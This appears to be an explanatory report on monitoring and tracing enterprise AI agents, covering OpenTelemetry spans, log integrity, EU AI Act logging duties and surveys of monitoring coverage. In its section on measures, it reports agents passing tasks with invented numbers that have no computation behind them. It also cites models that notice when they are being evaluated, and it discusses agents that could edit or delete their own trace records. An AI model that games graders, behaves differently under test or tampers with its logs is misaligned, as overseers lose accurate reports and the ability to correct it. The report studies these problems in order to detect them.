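# Runtime monitoring of AI systems in enterprises, and why their behaviour often goes unobserved

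## What does it mean to observe an AI system while it is running?

Runtime monitoring of an AI system means collecting and checking evidence of what the system does, either while it runs or soon afterwards. Engineers have long monitored ordinary software this way. Companies now also run AI systems that read documents, call other programs and change business records, and the methods that suit a web server catch only some of what can go wrong with these systems.

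### How an agent works

Agents are the systems that matter most here. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Willison (2025) recorded a shorter definition at an Anthropic workshop: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". The model is usually a large language model, a program that reads text and produces a continuation of it. Unlike conventional software, whose steps a programmer fixes in advance, an agent works out its steps as it runs.

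Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model receives the request along with standing instructions, such as never to file a claim without the user's confirmation, and a list of the tools it may use. It produces a tool call, which is short structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Conventional software around the model, called the harness, executes the call and appends the result to the text the model reads next, and the model then produces another call. The agent in the example transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim. When the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy. A run is the whole process, from the request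 to the final result.

During a run, the model works from its context, the text that the harness gives it. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) treats the context as short-term memory and distinguishes it from long-term memory, typically a database that the agent searches. The context has a limited size, and many frameworks make room by discarding the oldest text, which may include the rule about the user's confirmation.

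### Why two runs on the same request differ

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, usually with a random draw. Developers can turn the draw off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Outputs still vary, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. The largest cause is batching, in which a server processes each request together with other users' requests. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and because of rounding, the order changes the sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks. In an agent, one different word may lead to a different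 tool call and a different run from there on.

Engineers who control their own servers can remove this cause with specially written code, but other causes remain. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines agents that operate ordinary desktop software, and lists changes in the environment, ambiguous instructions and varying plans as well as the random draw.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with the temperature at zero wherever a model offered that setting. They calculated a consistency score for each task, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and averaged it over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, while four successes out of five give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Every model had low consistency on this measure. The agents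 tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which matters for tasks whose steps must follow a set order.

Average scores can hide differences between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repetitions of one coding agent on 32 scenarios. The overall quality index barely changed (mean 67.28 out of 100, standard deviation 0.94), yet 16 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. The developers had picked a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary, so the figure is probably not typical of the best systems. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, which covers five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, between 18 and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial and fail over five identical runs.

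### Telemetry, monitoring and observability

Since a second run may not repeat what happened in the first, anyone who wants to know what a system did needs evidence that it emitted at the time. Telemetry is the general name for this evidence, and it comes in a few standard forms. The definitions in OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project that supplies tools for producing such data, are the usual ones:

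- A log is a message with a timestamp. On its own it often lacks context, such as which request it belongs to.
- A metric is a number aggregated over a period, for instance the error rate per minute.
- A span covers a single operation, with a name, a start and end time, and details attached.
- A trace links the spans that belong to one request, and preserves which operation set off which.

An agent's trace is the record of one run. The top span covers the whole run, and each model call and tool call has its own span beneath it, under the naming conventions that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) counts tens to a few hundred spans in a typical run. Traces add to the final answer by showing where the time went, which step failed, and at what point two runs diverged, according to *A²E* (2026), which presents an auditing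 tool built on such traces.

Monitoring and observability are different, although the terms are often used as synonyms. A monitor is a rule, statistical test, model or person that examines telemetry and flags behaviour that somebody has decided beforehand is suspect. Observability is how far people can reconstruct a system's internal state and past actions from the data it emits, including to answer questions nobody foresaw. OpenTelemetry calls such questions "unknown unknowns", and considers instrumentation good if developers can troubleshoot a new problem without adding more.

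Suppose a company sets an alarm for any refund above $500. Some weeks later, a customer complains that the agent quoted a returns policy the company had withdrawn in the spring. The alarm, which only checks refund amounts, can't show how many other customers got the same answer. To find out, the company needs traces that include the documents the agent read. If nobody kept those traces, adding more alarms won't recover them.

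### From software operations to agents

These tools are older than the AI systems companies now apply them to. Wang and colleagues describe a progression from manual upkeep to rule-based automation, then to site reliability engineering, in which teams set explicit targets for a service and watch whether it meets them. According to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, by 2008 software developers were converging on DevOps, which joins development and operations into one cycle with automated tests throughout. As engineers split large programs into many small services, the request from a single click could pass through a dozen of them, and tracing became the way to follow it.

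Machine learning added a new kind of fault. A model that sorts loan applications can lose accuracy with no change to its code, because the applications themselves have changed since its training. Engineers call this drift, and watching for it became part of MLOps, the management of machine-learning models from training to live use. AgentOps is the newest of these names, for the upkeep of agents. (AIOps, confusingly, means something else: using machine learning to look after ordinary IT systems.)

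The argument for treating agents separately is that an agent may take the wrong action while every component works normally. Conventional software can fail this way too. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put black shoes in the cart when the customer asks for them. A developer can usually trace such a bug to particular lines of code, but an agent's mistake may have no such source, and the agent may handle the same request correctly the next time.

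### Up, finished and right

An operator who reports that an agent is working could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

Web servers answer a successful request with the status code 200, and operations teams commonly treat a service that returns it as healthy. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that for agents, this code is not evidence of correctness. Nor does it show that the run will end, because an agent can keep delegating a task to further agents until it hits a time limit, while every server keeps responding.

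After a run finishes, the last message may read "Your flight has been booked" even though the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses this example and treats the state of the database, rather than the message, as the outcome.

The hardest of these to establish is whether the result is right. Wang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling agent in a clinic. A patient asks to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first, then finds no free slot. Each tool call returns a success code, so a conventional log monitor may well not raise an alarm, even though the agent has broken the one condition the patient set. In their other example, an expense agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and the trace shows a normal path from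 receipt to payment.

Checking the end state would catch both of these, but it would miss an agent that does damage along the way and then corrects the end state. The same researchers ran agents on small administrative tasks 96 times, with a fault planted in most runs. With a repair step at the end, 99% of the runs reached the correct final state, but only half had avoided an unsafe operation along the way, such as altering the wrong customer's order, which the repair could not undo. Delay makes the problem worse because a fault's symptom may appear much later. *Towards an Agent Operating System* describes an outdated memory entry that an agent retrieves at step 3 and that leads to a visible failure at step 18.

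### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers test agents before release with evaluations, or evals, in which they give the system a task and grade what it does. According to Anthropic's guide to evals, developers can repeat these tests at will, and no customer suffers when the system fails. Evals also come with criteria for success, whereas in live use there are no correct answers to check against, and problems reach users before the company hears of them. Because of these advantages, observing live use should supplement evals rather than replace them.

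One reason to observe an AI system while it is running is that its results vary between runs, so a single run is only a sample. If an agent succeeds at a task three times in four, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is only about 42%. Another reason is that real users word the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues had a model reword each task without changing its meaning, and this affected the success rate of many of the agents.

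Tools and data also change after release, such as when companies migrate databases or suppliers alter their interfaces. There is less evidence than one might expect that these changes cause problems. In the same study, most models coped well when the researchers injected tool failures or changed data formats, although these tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. A company that reruns its tests after each change will catch some problems, provided it knows the change has happened.

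A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were under evaluation, which raises the suspicion, unconfirmed in their account, that they behave differently in deployment. If so, running more tests of the same kind would not help much, because they would all show only how the model behaves under test.

### Measures that a system can game

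Tests and monitors both rely on measures, but a company can rarely measure exactly what it wants. Instead, it scores or rewards a substitute, called a proxy measure. Anthropic warns in its guide that if a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, the team may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything, which raises the score but makes the product worse.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. It is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. An agent asked to calculate a figure can instead type in a plausible number, and it gets full marks if the number matches the reference answer. Sediqin and colleagues looked for this by tracing each answer back through the saved record of the run. Every model they tested had some passes with no traceable computation behind them. The true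 rate may be higher, because their method would miss an invented value that the agent had passed through a working script. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes survived all their checks, but the rest did not necessarily involve cheating, because a pass could also fail if the result was unstable or the researchers could not rerun the grader.

Adversarial optimisation is a search for behaviour or data that exploits weaknesses in a measure. An outsider can carry out this search deliberately, or the system's own training can do so without anyone intending it. IBM's *Why observability is essential for AI agents* mentions a fraud detector that loses accuracy as criminals develop new tactics, and recommends retraining it on updated data. IBM classifies this as drift, but it is also adversarial because criminals change their tactics in response to the detector. If they can also influence which transactions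 end up in the updated data, they can exploit the retraining too.

Observation matters more when a company turns records of a system's use into the data or reward that changes the system, as with the coding assistant Composer. The next version learns from the same records that show what the system did, so it can learn to repeat a fault that nobody notices in them.

An AI system is also harder to observe while it is still being trained. Suppose that a support agent is rewarded whenever a customer leaves the chat without complaining. Training reinforces better answers, but also answers that make people give up. Both raise the reward, so the company cannot tell from the reward alone whether the agent is helping customers. Comparing the agent with its past behaviour helps less than usual, because each round of training may change what is normal. The company needs a held-out measure that it never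 uses for training, such as whether the same customer has to come back with the same problem. It also needs traces detailed enough to investigate when that measure and the reward diverge.

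## What must be recorded to reconstruct what an AI system did?

Even a long trace is of little use if it omits the one detail that separates a right action from a wrong one. Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests by chat. On 9 June a customer asks to return $180 headphones that arrived 41 days earlier, on 29 April. The shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 on 1 April, so the agent should refuse. But the old policy is still in the document store, and the agent's search retrieves it. The agent approves the refund, and every call returns success.

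### A wrong refund, span by span

The run produces eight spans.

| Span | Operation | Details attached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run of the refund agent | Started by customer C-204 in the web chat, 9 June, 14:02 |
| 2 | Model call | Model requests an order lookup |
| 3 | Tool call: look up order | Input: order 7731. Result: headphones, $180, delivered 29 April |
| 4 | Model call | Model requests a policy search |
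| 5 | Retrieval: search policies | Query: return period for headphones. Result: returns policy, version 3, valid until 31 March, 60 days |
| 6 | Model call | Model requests a refund, since 41 days is within 60 |
| 7 | Tool call: issue refund | Input: order 7731, $180. Result: accepted, refund R-552 |
| 8 | Model call | Message to the customer: the refund is on its way |

The error is visible in span 5, where the policy's end date falls before the date of the run. The rest of the trace looks normal, since the agent called sensible tools in a sensible order and the model reasoned correctly from the text it had. Without the policy's version and end date, a reviewer would see only that the agent looked up the order, checked the policy and paid.

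Recording only the document's name could mislead the reviewer. Suppose the shop deletes version 3 in July. A reviewer who then opens "returns policy" would find the 30-day rule and conclude that the model ignored it. The shop might spend weeks rewriting the prompt when the fault was in the document store. The trace therefore needs either the retrieved text or a version number that leads to a preserved copy.

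*Towards an Agent Operating System* describes the same weakness in general terms, saying that OpenTelemetry's spans do not capture how fresh a memory is or where a piece of reasoning came from. The paper proposes traces that link every output to the reasoning, tool calls and memory retrievals behind it, and record the age of each item. Ordinary measurements do catch other faults. AAIF, the foundation that hosts a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, describes a sales agent at Port of Context that kept hitting a usage limit late in its runs. Someone counted tokens and found that this happened because the agent was pulling too much raw text into its context.

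### The fields a usable record needs

The same $180 could have left the shop's account for other reasons. An employee may have approved an exception. The model may have read the current policy and not followed it, applied an old rule saved in its long-term memory, or received an instruction to pay from another agent. The payment would look identical in the payment system in each case, so the record has to contain enough for a reviewer to tell which of these happened.

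| What to record | What it settles in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Who or what started the run | Whether a customer, an employee, a scheduled job or another agent asked for the refund |
| Model and prompt versions | Whether the wrong refunds began after a change to either, and which other runs used the same versions |
| Retrieved content, with its version and date | Whether the agent read the policy in force |
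| Tool inputs and results | Whether the agent paid the right amount on the right order |
| Permissions used | Which account the agent acted under, and whether that account could pay $180 without help |
| Approvals | Whether a person agreed, and what that person saw at the time |
| Memory reads and writes | Whether an old rule came from memory, and whether this run saved it for later ones |
| Hand-offs between agents | What instructions and facts one agent passed to the next |
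| Final effect in the outside system | Whether the money actually left the account |

Some of these are easy to record badly. The model name in a request may be an alias that the supplier later points to a newer model, so the record should also include the name returned with the response. "Accepted" in span 7 means only that the payment provider took the request. The bank may still reject it, and the shop has to look up R-552 in the provider's ledger to find out.

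Memory complicates reconstruction because what an agent saves in one run can affect later runs. If the agent saves a note that customers have 60 days to get a refund, deleting the old policy will not stop the wrong refunds. The shop has to find the note and every run that read it, which it can do only if each memory entry includes the ID of the run that wrote it.

Some researchers would add the model's reasoning text to the list. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a logging scheme that links reasoning steps, plans and reflections to the actions that follow them and to the surrounding inputs and outputs. In the refund run, the reasoning in span 6 would speed up the diagnosis by showing that the model relied on a 60-day rule, though it would not show that the rule had expired.

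A full record lets the shop test what caused the error, though it can't repeat the run exactly because the model may pick different tokens the next time. The shop can give the model the saved context again, with version 4 of the policy in place of version 3, and count how often the agent refuses. If it refuses nearly every time, the outdated document probably caused the error, but if it still pays, the document store was not the only problem.

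### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Two tools can exchange traces only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry publishes such names as semantic conventions, and it has a set for generative AI. The span types match the refund trace closely:

- An `invoke_agent` span covers one agent's run, like span 1. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also defines `create_agent`, mainly for agents that a company sets up on a remote service.
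- A model call takes its name from the operation and the model, for example "chat" followed by the model's name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends marking it as a call to an outside service, or as internal if the model runs inside the same process.
- An `execute_tool` span covers a tool call, like spans 3 and 7, and its name includes the name of the tool.
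- A retrieval span covers a document search, like span 5.
- An `invoke_workflow` span groups work that involves several steps or agents.

Each span carries attributes, which are named values. The main ones for a model call are the supplier, the model requested, the model that responded, the numbers of input and output tokens, and the type of any error. A conversation identifier links the runs in one chat. The conventions also have a place for evaluation results, such as a grade from a model judge. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, points out that OpenTelemetry represents the grade but does not produce it.

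Instrumentation records prompts, responses, tool inputs and tool results only if a developer switches this on, because they can contain personal data. According to TrueFoundry, support for recording them varies between programming languages. Microsoft advises developers who use its agent framework to record them only in development or testing.

That advice is reasonable for privacy, but it would remove most of the evidence from the refund trace. Spans 3, 5 and 7 would contain only a tool name, a duration and a success status. The trace would still be well-formed, but the shop couldn't use it to find the error. The fix is fairly easy in this case, because a policy's version and end date are not personal data. A developer can attach them to span 5 as extra attributes and leave out the customer's messages, but someone has to anticipate the need before the wrong refund happens.

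The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 changed how traces store chat history, because recording each message as a separate event had made long conversations hard to query. It also renamed the supplier attribute from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a dashboard filtering on the old name would miss spans that use the new one. Version 1.40 added the retrieval span and 1.41 added the workflow span. As of May 2026, all the conventions had the status "Development", which means they may still change. They have since moved to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, and TrueFoundry still gives their status there as Development.

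Upgrading a system does not necessarily change the attribute names it records. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, existing instrumentation should keep emitting the older names, from version 1.36 or earlier, until a developer opts in to the newer ones. Two agents in the same company can therefore use different names while both following the OpenTelemetry conventions. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, documents a way to rename attributes before they reach its product. Renaming fixes mismatched names but cannot supply missing data, such as a policy date that no program recorded.

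### How one trace follows a request between services

The refund run stays inside one program, but a larger shop might split the work between a chat agent that talks to the customer and a payments agent that handles the payment by calling a tool on a third machine. Each program writes its own spans, which need a shared identifier so they can be joined.

The usual method is a web standard called W3C Trace Context. When the chat agent starts a run, its tracing library generates a random 32-character hexadecimal identifier for the trace and a 16-character one for each span. When the chat agent calls the payments agent, the library adds a `traceparent` header to the request, containing the trace identifier and the identifier of the calling span. The payments agent's library reads the header, reuses the trace identifier, and records the calling span as the parent of its own. It then adds its own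 `traceparent` header when the payments agent calls the tool. Afterwards, a search for the trace identifier returns the spans from all three programs.

The chain breaks wherever a program doesn't pass on the header. IBM's *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a system of five agents that each record their model and tool calls in a separate log, so an engineer has to join the logs to follow a request across agents. The paper notes that this would be unnecessary if the agents sent the trace context over A2A, the protocol they use to delegate tasks to one another.

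Tools raise the same difficulty. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard connection between AI applications and outside tools or data. AAIF reports that the MCP specification of 28 July 2026 fixes the names of fields that carry trace context, so one trace can continue into the server behind a tool. The specification also deprecates MCP's own logging feature. Two months later, Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, credited the new version with better access control but still faulted MCP for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. These accounts are compatible because standard field names do not oblige any server to read the trace context or record a span.

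An outside payment provider usually will not share its internal spans either, so the shop has to rely on a business identifier, such as R-552, that appears in both companies' records. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions data scattered among companies that do not share it as one obstacle to monitoring agents.

### Where to capture the evidence

A company can collect evidence inside the agent's program, at a gateway between the program and the model or tools, or in the operating system. Each location lets it record different parts of the refund run.

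| Point of capture | What it sees | What it misses | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Model calls, tool calls, memory, retrieved documents, hand-offs | Programs that a tool starts; agents built without the framework; whatever a developer left switched off | The policy's version and date, if a developer attached them |
| Gateway | All traffic that passes through it, including traffic from agents that nobody instrumented | Steps inside the agent's program; calls that take another route | The policy text in the next model request, and the $180 payment if tool calls also pass through |
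| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections, including ones the agent's own telemetry omits | What the actions mean; usually the content of encrypted traffic; agents on a supplier's machines | Connections to the document store and the payment service |

The agent framework can record the most detail because it handles the agent's steps directly. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* distinguishes frameworks with built-in instrumentation from those that rely on an external library. Built-in instrumentation saves developers work. An external library can be updated separately from the framework, but it may become outdated when the framework changes.

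A gateway is a server that receives requests meant for the model or the tools and forwards them. Each call sends the model the whole context, so a gateway in front of the model would capture the words "60 days" even if the framework recorded nothing. It would capture the policy's end date only if the retrieval tool had included that date in the text. A gateway can also block a call before it takes effect, whereas a trace in a database is only useful afterwards.

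Operating-system capture is the least informative about a refund, but it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) note in *Traccia* that watching processor use, memory and system calls can reveal anomalies with little overhead, while tracing inside the application follows queries, retrieval and tool use. If a coding agent writes a script that opens a network connection when run, the framework may record one successful tool call, and only operating-system capture shows where the script connected.

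An agent's own telemetry records its tool calls and the steps that led to them. A gateway in front of the tools records the same calls, so Kovrr, a company that sells cyber-risk software, goes too far in arguing that the telemetry is the only source that captures the boundary where the agent acts. The practical approach is to check one source against another. If the payment ledger shows 412 refunds in a week and the traces show 405, seven refunds happened outside the recorded runs, which the traces alone would not have shown.

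### Protecting, redacting and keeping the record

In most frameworks, the agent's own process emits the spans. An agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to change or delete them, by accident or otherwise. The Observer opinion article *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) cites the 1995 collapse of the British bank Barings, where the trader Nick Leeson hid losses of about £827 million while controlling the back office that recorded his trades. The article concludes that companies need at least one trusted record of an agent's actions that the agent can neither control nor change.

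The simplest protection is to send each span immediately to a separate store where the agent can add entries but not edit them. Hashing makes changes detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does, so if someone edits "version 3" to "version 4" in span 5, its fingerprint no longer matches. If each entry also includes the previous entry's fingerprint, removing an entry from the middle leaves a visible break.

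Algen.AI's platform Traccia applies this idea by adding trace data to a ledger with SHA-256 hashes. Someone who controls an entire ledger of this kind can rewrite it and recompute every hash, unless an independent party holds a copy of a recent one. A valid hash also shows only that an entry has not changed since the system hashed it, not that the entry was true or that the agent recorded everything it did.

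Redaction makes it harder to reconstruct what a system did, and the choice of what to remove matters more than the choice of tool. Oracle compares two products for tracing language models, Langfuse and LangSmith. Langfuse can mask sensitive data inside the application before it leaves, or centrally on arrival if a company hosts the enterprise version itself. LangSmith can hide inputs and outputs. Masking inside the application is safer for the customer because the trace store never receives the data, but an investigator can never recover it. Central masking lets a company enforce one rule for all its agents, but the data leaves the application unmasked.

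Hiding every input and output would remove the policy document's version along with the customer's name. The shop would do better to mask the name and card number and keep the order number, the amount and the document version. If it always replaces a given name with the same code, investigators can still find that customer's other runs. Hashing hides the name less well than it appears to, because anyone with a customer list can hash each name on it and compare the results.

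A company also has to keep traces for longer than it takes to discover a fault. The shop may notice its wrong refunds only when accountants compare them with the policy at the end of the quarter. To limit storage costs, many companies keep only a sample of their traces, commonly every trace with an error and a fraction of the rest. A run that issues a wrong refund counts as a success, so if the shop keeps one successful run in ten, each wrong refund has a 90% chance of losing its trace. The shop could avoid this by keeping the trace of every run that moves money, whatever its status.

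### What agent frameworks emit in practice

*The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a report by Partnership on AI, finds that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records that enterprises need to monitor agents. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil-society groups. It does not sell monitoring tools, whereas much of the commentary on this subject comes from companies that do.

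Product documentation suggests why the records exist but are inconsistent. Google Cloud recommends its Agent Development Kit because the kit relies on OpenTelemetry, and its monitoring service builds metrics from data that follows the generative AI conventions. Honeycomb reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sets many of the standard attributes by itself, including the conversation, model and tool name, but Honeycomb still uses it as an example of telemetry that may need remapping. Microsoft's framework can emit prompts and tool results, but Microsoft advises against turning this on in live use. A company that runs all of these products would know which tools its agents called. The settings its developers chose for each product would determine whether it could also find an expired policy in a trace.

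Traces from different frameworks can be compared if someone converts them to a shared format. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) did this for an agent that draws up study plans, running it in both Google's kit and LangChain, a popular open-source framework. The study had first checked its measures on 72 runs of synthetic traces with a known structure. As expected, an agent with a fixed two-step path had the least varied behaviour, and one that planned before acting had more. This is good evidence that frameworks can be compared on the structure of their runs, but little evidence that their traces contain the fields needed to judge whether a refund was right.

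In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) audited one platform in detail, Fetch.ai's Agentverse, a cloud service for hosting agents. They catalogued 204 documented endpoints, the addresses through which other programs use the service, and tested each category with a live account. They identified 62 missing capabilities, eight of them in observability. Agentverse had no tracing compatible with OpenTelemetry. Customers could get an agent's recent logs only by requesting them repeatedly, could not search them, and lost older entries as new ones arrived.

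If the refund agent had run there, its logs might well have disappeared before the shop noticed a problem. The audit also found that agents in one account share the same stored credentials. Dey and Viradecha treat this as a security problem, but it also weakens the record, because an outside system that receives only a shared credential cannot identify which agent used it. These results do not carry over to the large cloud providers, because Agentverse is built around a blockchain and open registration. Dey and Viradecha also note that the service was changing while they tested it.

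Buyers of finished products often cannot tell in advance whether they will be able to monitor individual runs. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that researchers from MIT, Cambridge and elsewhere compiled an index of AI agents and found that public information leaves this unclear for many enterprise agents. The finding is mainly about what vendors disclose, since some of these products may well offer such monitoring without advertising it.

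### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in hiring, in credit scoring and as a safety component of products such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent would almost certainly not be classed as high-risk. If a bank used a similar agent to assess people's loan applications, four articles of the Act would apply.

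- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support the monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72.
- Article 19 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law sets a different rule.
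- Article 26 covers the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. It must monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions, suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it sees a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system, which collects and analyses data on performance over the system's lifetime according to a written plan.

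These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Glassman (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated*, also tells business readers that most high-risk obligations now start in December 2027.

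A technical trace comes closest to satisfying Article 12, which sets purposes for the logs but no format. A loan agent that emitted OpenTelemetry spans would be recording events automatically, but spans without any content probably would not be enough. If the agent had relied on an expired lending rule, a list of tool names and durations would not help anyone identify the risk, which is a purpose of the logs under the article.

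Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their own control. A trace store that deletes entries after 30 days, or keeps only a small sample of successful runs, is hard to reconcile with that minimum. A bank that rents a finished agent may hold few of the logs, while the supplier holds the rest, so the bank needs a contract that gives it access. Six months may also be too short if a customer disputes a loan a year later, but data-protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

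A trace cannot fulfil the duties that concern what people do with the logs. Article 26 requires someone to watch the system and suspend it when necessary, and Article 72 requires someone to analyse its performance and act on the results. Naik and colleagues similarly distinguish observability, which describes what happened, from governance, which enforces rules about it. They map the evidence packages their platform produces to Articles 12, 14, 19, 26(6) and 50, but this mapping is their own reading of the law and omits Article 72. Article 14, which it includes, requires effective human oversight, and a trace showing that an employee clicked "approve" on a loan does not prove that the employee understood the case.

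## How much of what enterprise AI systems do is monitored?

Published figures for the share of companies that monitor their agents range from about 42% to 89%. Nearly all come from surveys paid for by companies that sell monitoring tools, security products or advice. Much of the variation comes from differences in who was surveyed, what they were asked, and whether the survey counted companies or agents.

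### How many companies monitor their agents

New Relic, which sells observability software, produced the largest of the surveys that ask directly about monitoring, its 2026 forecast, with the research firm Enterprise Technology Research. According to Young (2026), in *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast*, the survey covered 2,575 IT and engineering leaders and practitioners, and a quarter of organisations had put agents into production with no monitoring. Another quarter either had not deployed agents or did not plan to monitor them.

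Under30CEO, a business site, reports more figures from the forecast's financial services edition. Across the wider group, 44% monitor agentic systems, compared with 38% of the 278 respondents in finance. In finance, 22% of firms run agents with no monitoring.

The 44% is a share of all companies, including those without agents. If the 44% who monitor agents and the 25% who run them unmonitored are separate groups that together make up all the companies with agents in production, about 64% of companies with agents monitor them. The same calculation for finance gives 63%, so the lower figure of 38% for finance may reflect fewer firms with agents rather than worse oversight. The gap between 38% and 44% is also about as large as the sampling error for 278 people. The 44% would rise to 77% within a year if companies carried out the plans respondents reported.

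Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) comes from another seller of observability software. The survey reached 919 senior leaders in November and December 2025, all of them directly involved in agentic AI at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. The report prints the answer options, which makes its figures easier to interpret than most. Asked how they monitor and analyse agentic systems, respondents could choose several methods:

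- 59% use outcome metrics, such as how well an agent does its task and how long it takes.
- 52% use logging, metrics and traceability tools.
- 47% use automated detection of anomalies or drift.
- 44% review the communication between agents by hand.
- 36% audit conversations or messages.

Only 1% of Dynatrace's respondents said that they do not monitor communication between agents. Dynatrace surveyed only people who work on agents and counted even limited tracking as monitoring, which may explain why its result differs so much from New Relic's quarter. A company that tracks only how quickly its refund agent finishes could tick the first option without learning that the agent was reading an expired policy.

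A much smaller share of respondents to the same survey, 27%, said they record comprehensive logs and traces to validate agentic AI. Some companies may keep such logs for debugging and not think of them as validation, so the true share could be higher. Still, companies that have a logging tool evidently don't always keep comprehensive records.

The highest figures come from a survey by LangChain, the company behind the LangChain framework, in which 89% of respondents had some observability for their agents and 52% ran evaluations. The lowest figure comes from a survey of more than 160 security leaders by the security company NeuralTrust. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports that 42% of them use activity monitoring to observe agents.

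### What share of agents is monitored

A company that monitors one agent out of 50 counts as a company that monitors agents. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces they call, instead asked companies what share of their agents they monitor or secure. The blogger t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, in *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, quotes Gravitee's report as finding that companies actively monitor or secure 47.1% of their agents on average. Gravitee's press release (2026) gives nearly the opposite, that 47% of agents are *not* monitored and not secured. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) puts the unmonitored share at 53%, which agrees with the blogger's figure, so Gravitee probably swapped the two shares in its release.

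Both versions come to roughly half, so the swap makes little difference. The choice between "and" and "or" matters more, because an agent with tightly restricted permissions and no telemetry is arguably secured without being monitored. If respondents counted agents that were monitored *or* secured, the monitored share is at most 47.1%. If they counted agents that were monitored *and* secured, as CSO Online words it, the share is at least 47.1%.

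CSO Online also explains where Gravitee's headline number came from. In December 2025, the polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 people in the US and UK, who reported an average of 36.9 agents per company. Multiplying this by an official estimate of 85,250 companies with at least 250 employees gives about 3.1 million agents, of which Gravitee called about 1.5 million at risk. That figure applies the average company's share of unmonitored agents to the total number of agents. The average gives a company with five agents the same weight as one with 500, so if companies with more agents monitor a larger share of them, the real number of unmonitored agents is smaller.

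OODA Loop's secondary account, *Most enterprises can't stop stage three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds*, gives Gravitee's sample as 919, followed by a claim that only 21% have runtime visibility into their agents. The 21% figure appears in neither the release nor CSO Online's article, so it is safer not to rely on it.

EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (December 2026) reports on a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, which the accounting and consulting firm ran with Oxford Economics. Of these leaders, 52% said their organisations apply live monitoring to most or all of their AI agents. Although 65% said they can halt an agent immediately, only 6% said they can monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them.

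Another EY figure is easy to confuse with this one. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a February poll of 500 US technology leaders, in which 52% of department-level AI initiatives lacked formal approval or oversight. That figure counts projects, and one that lacks approval can still emit usable traces.

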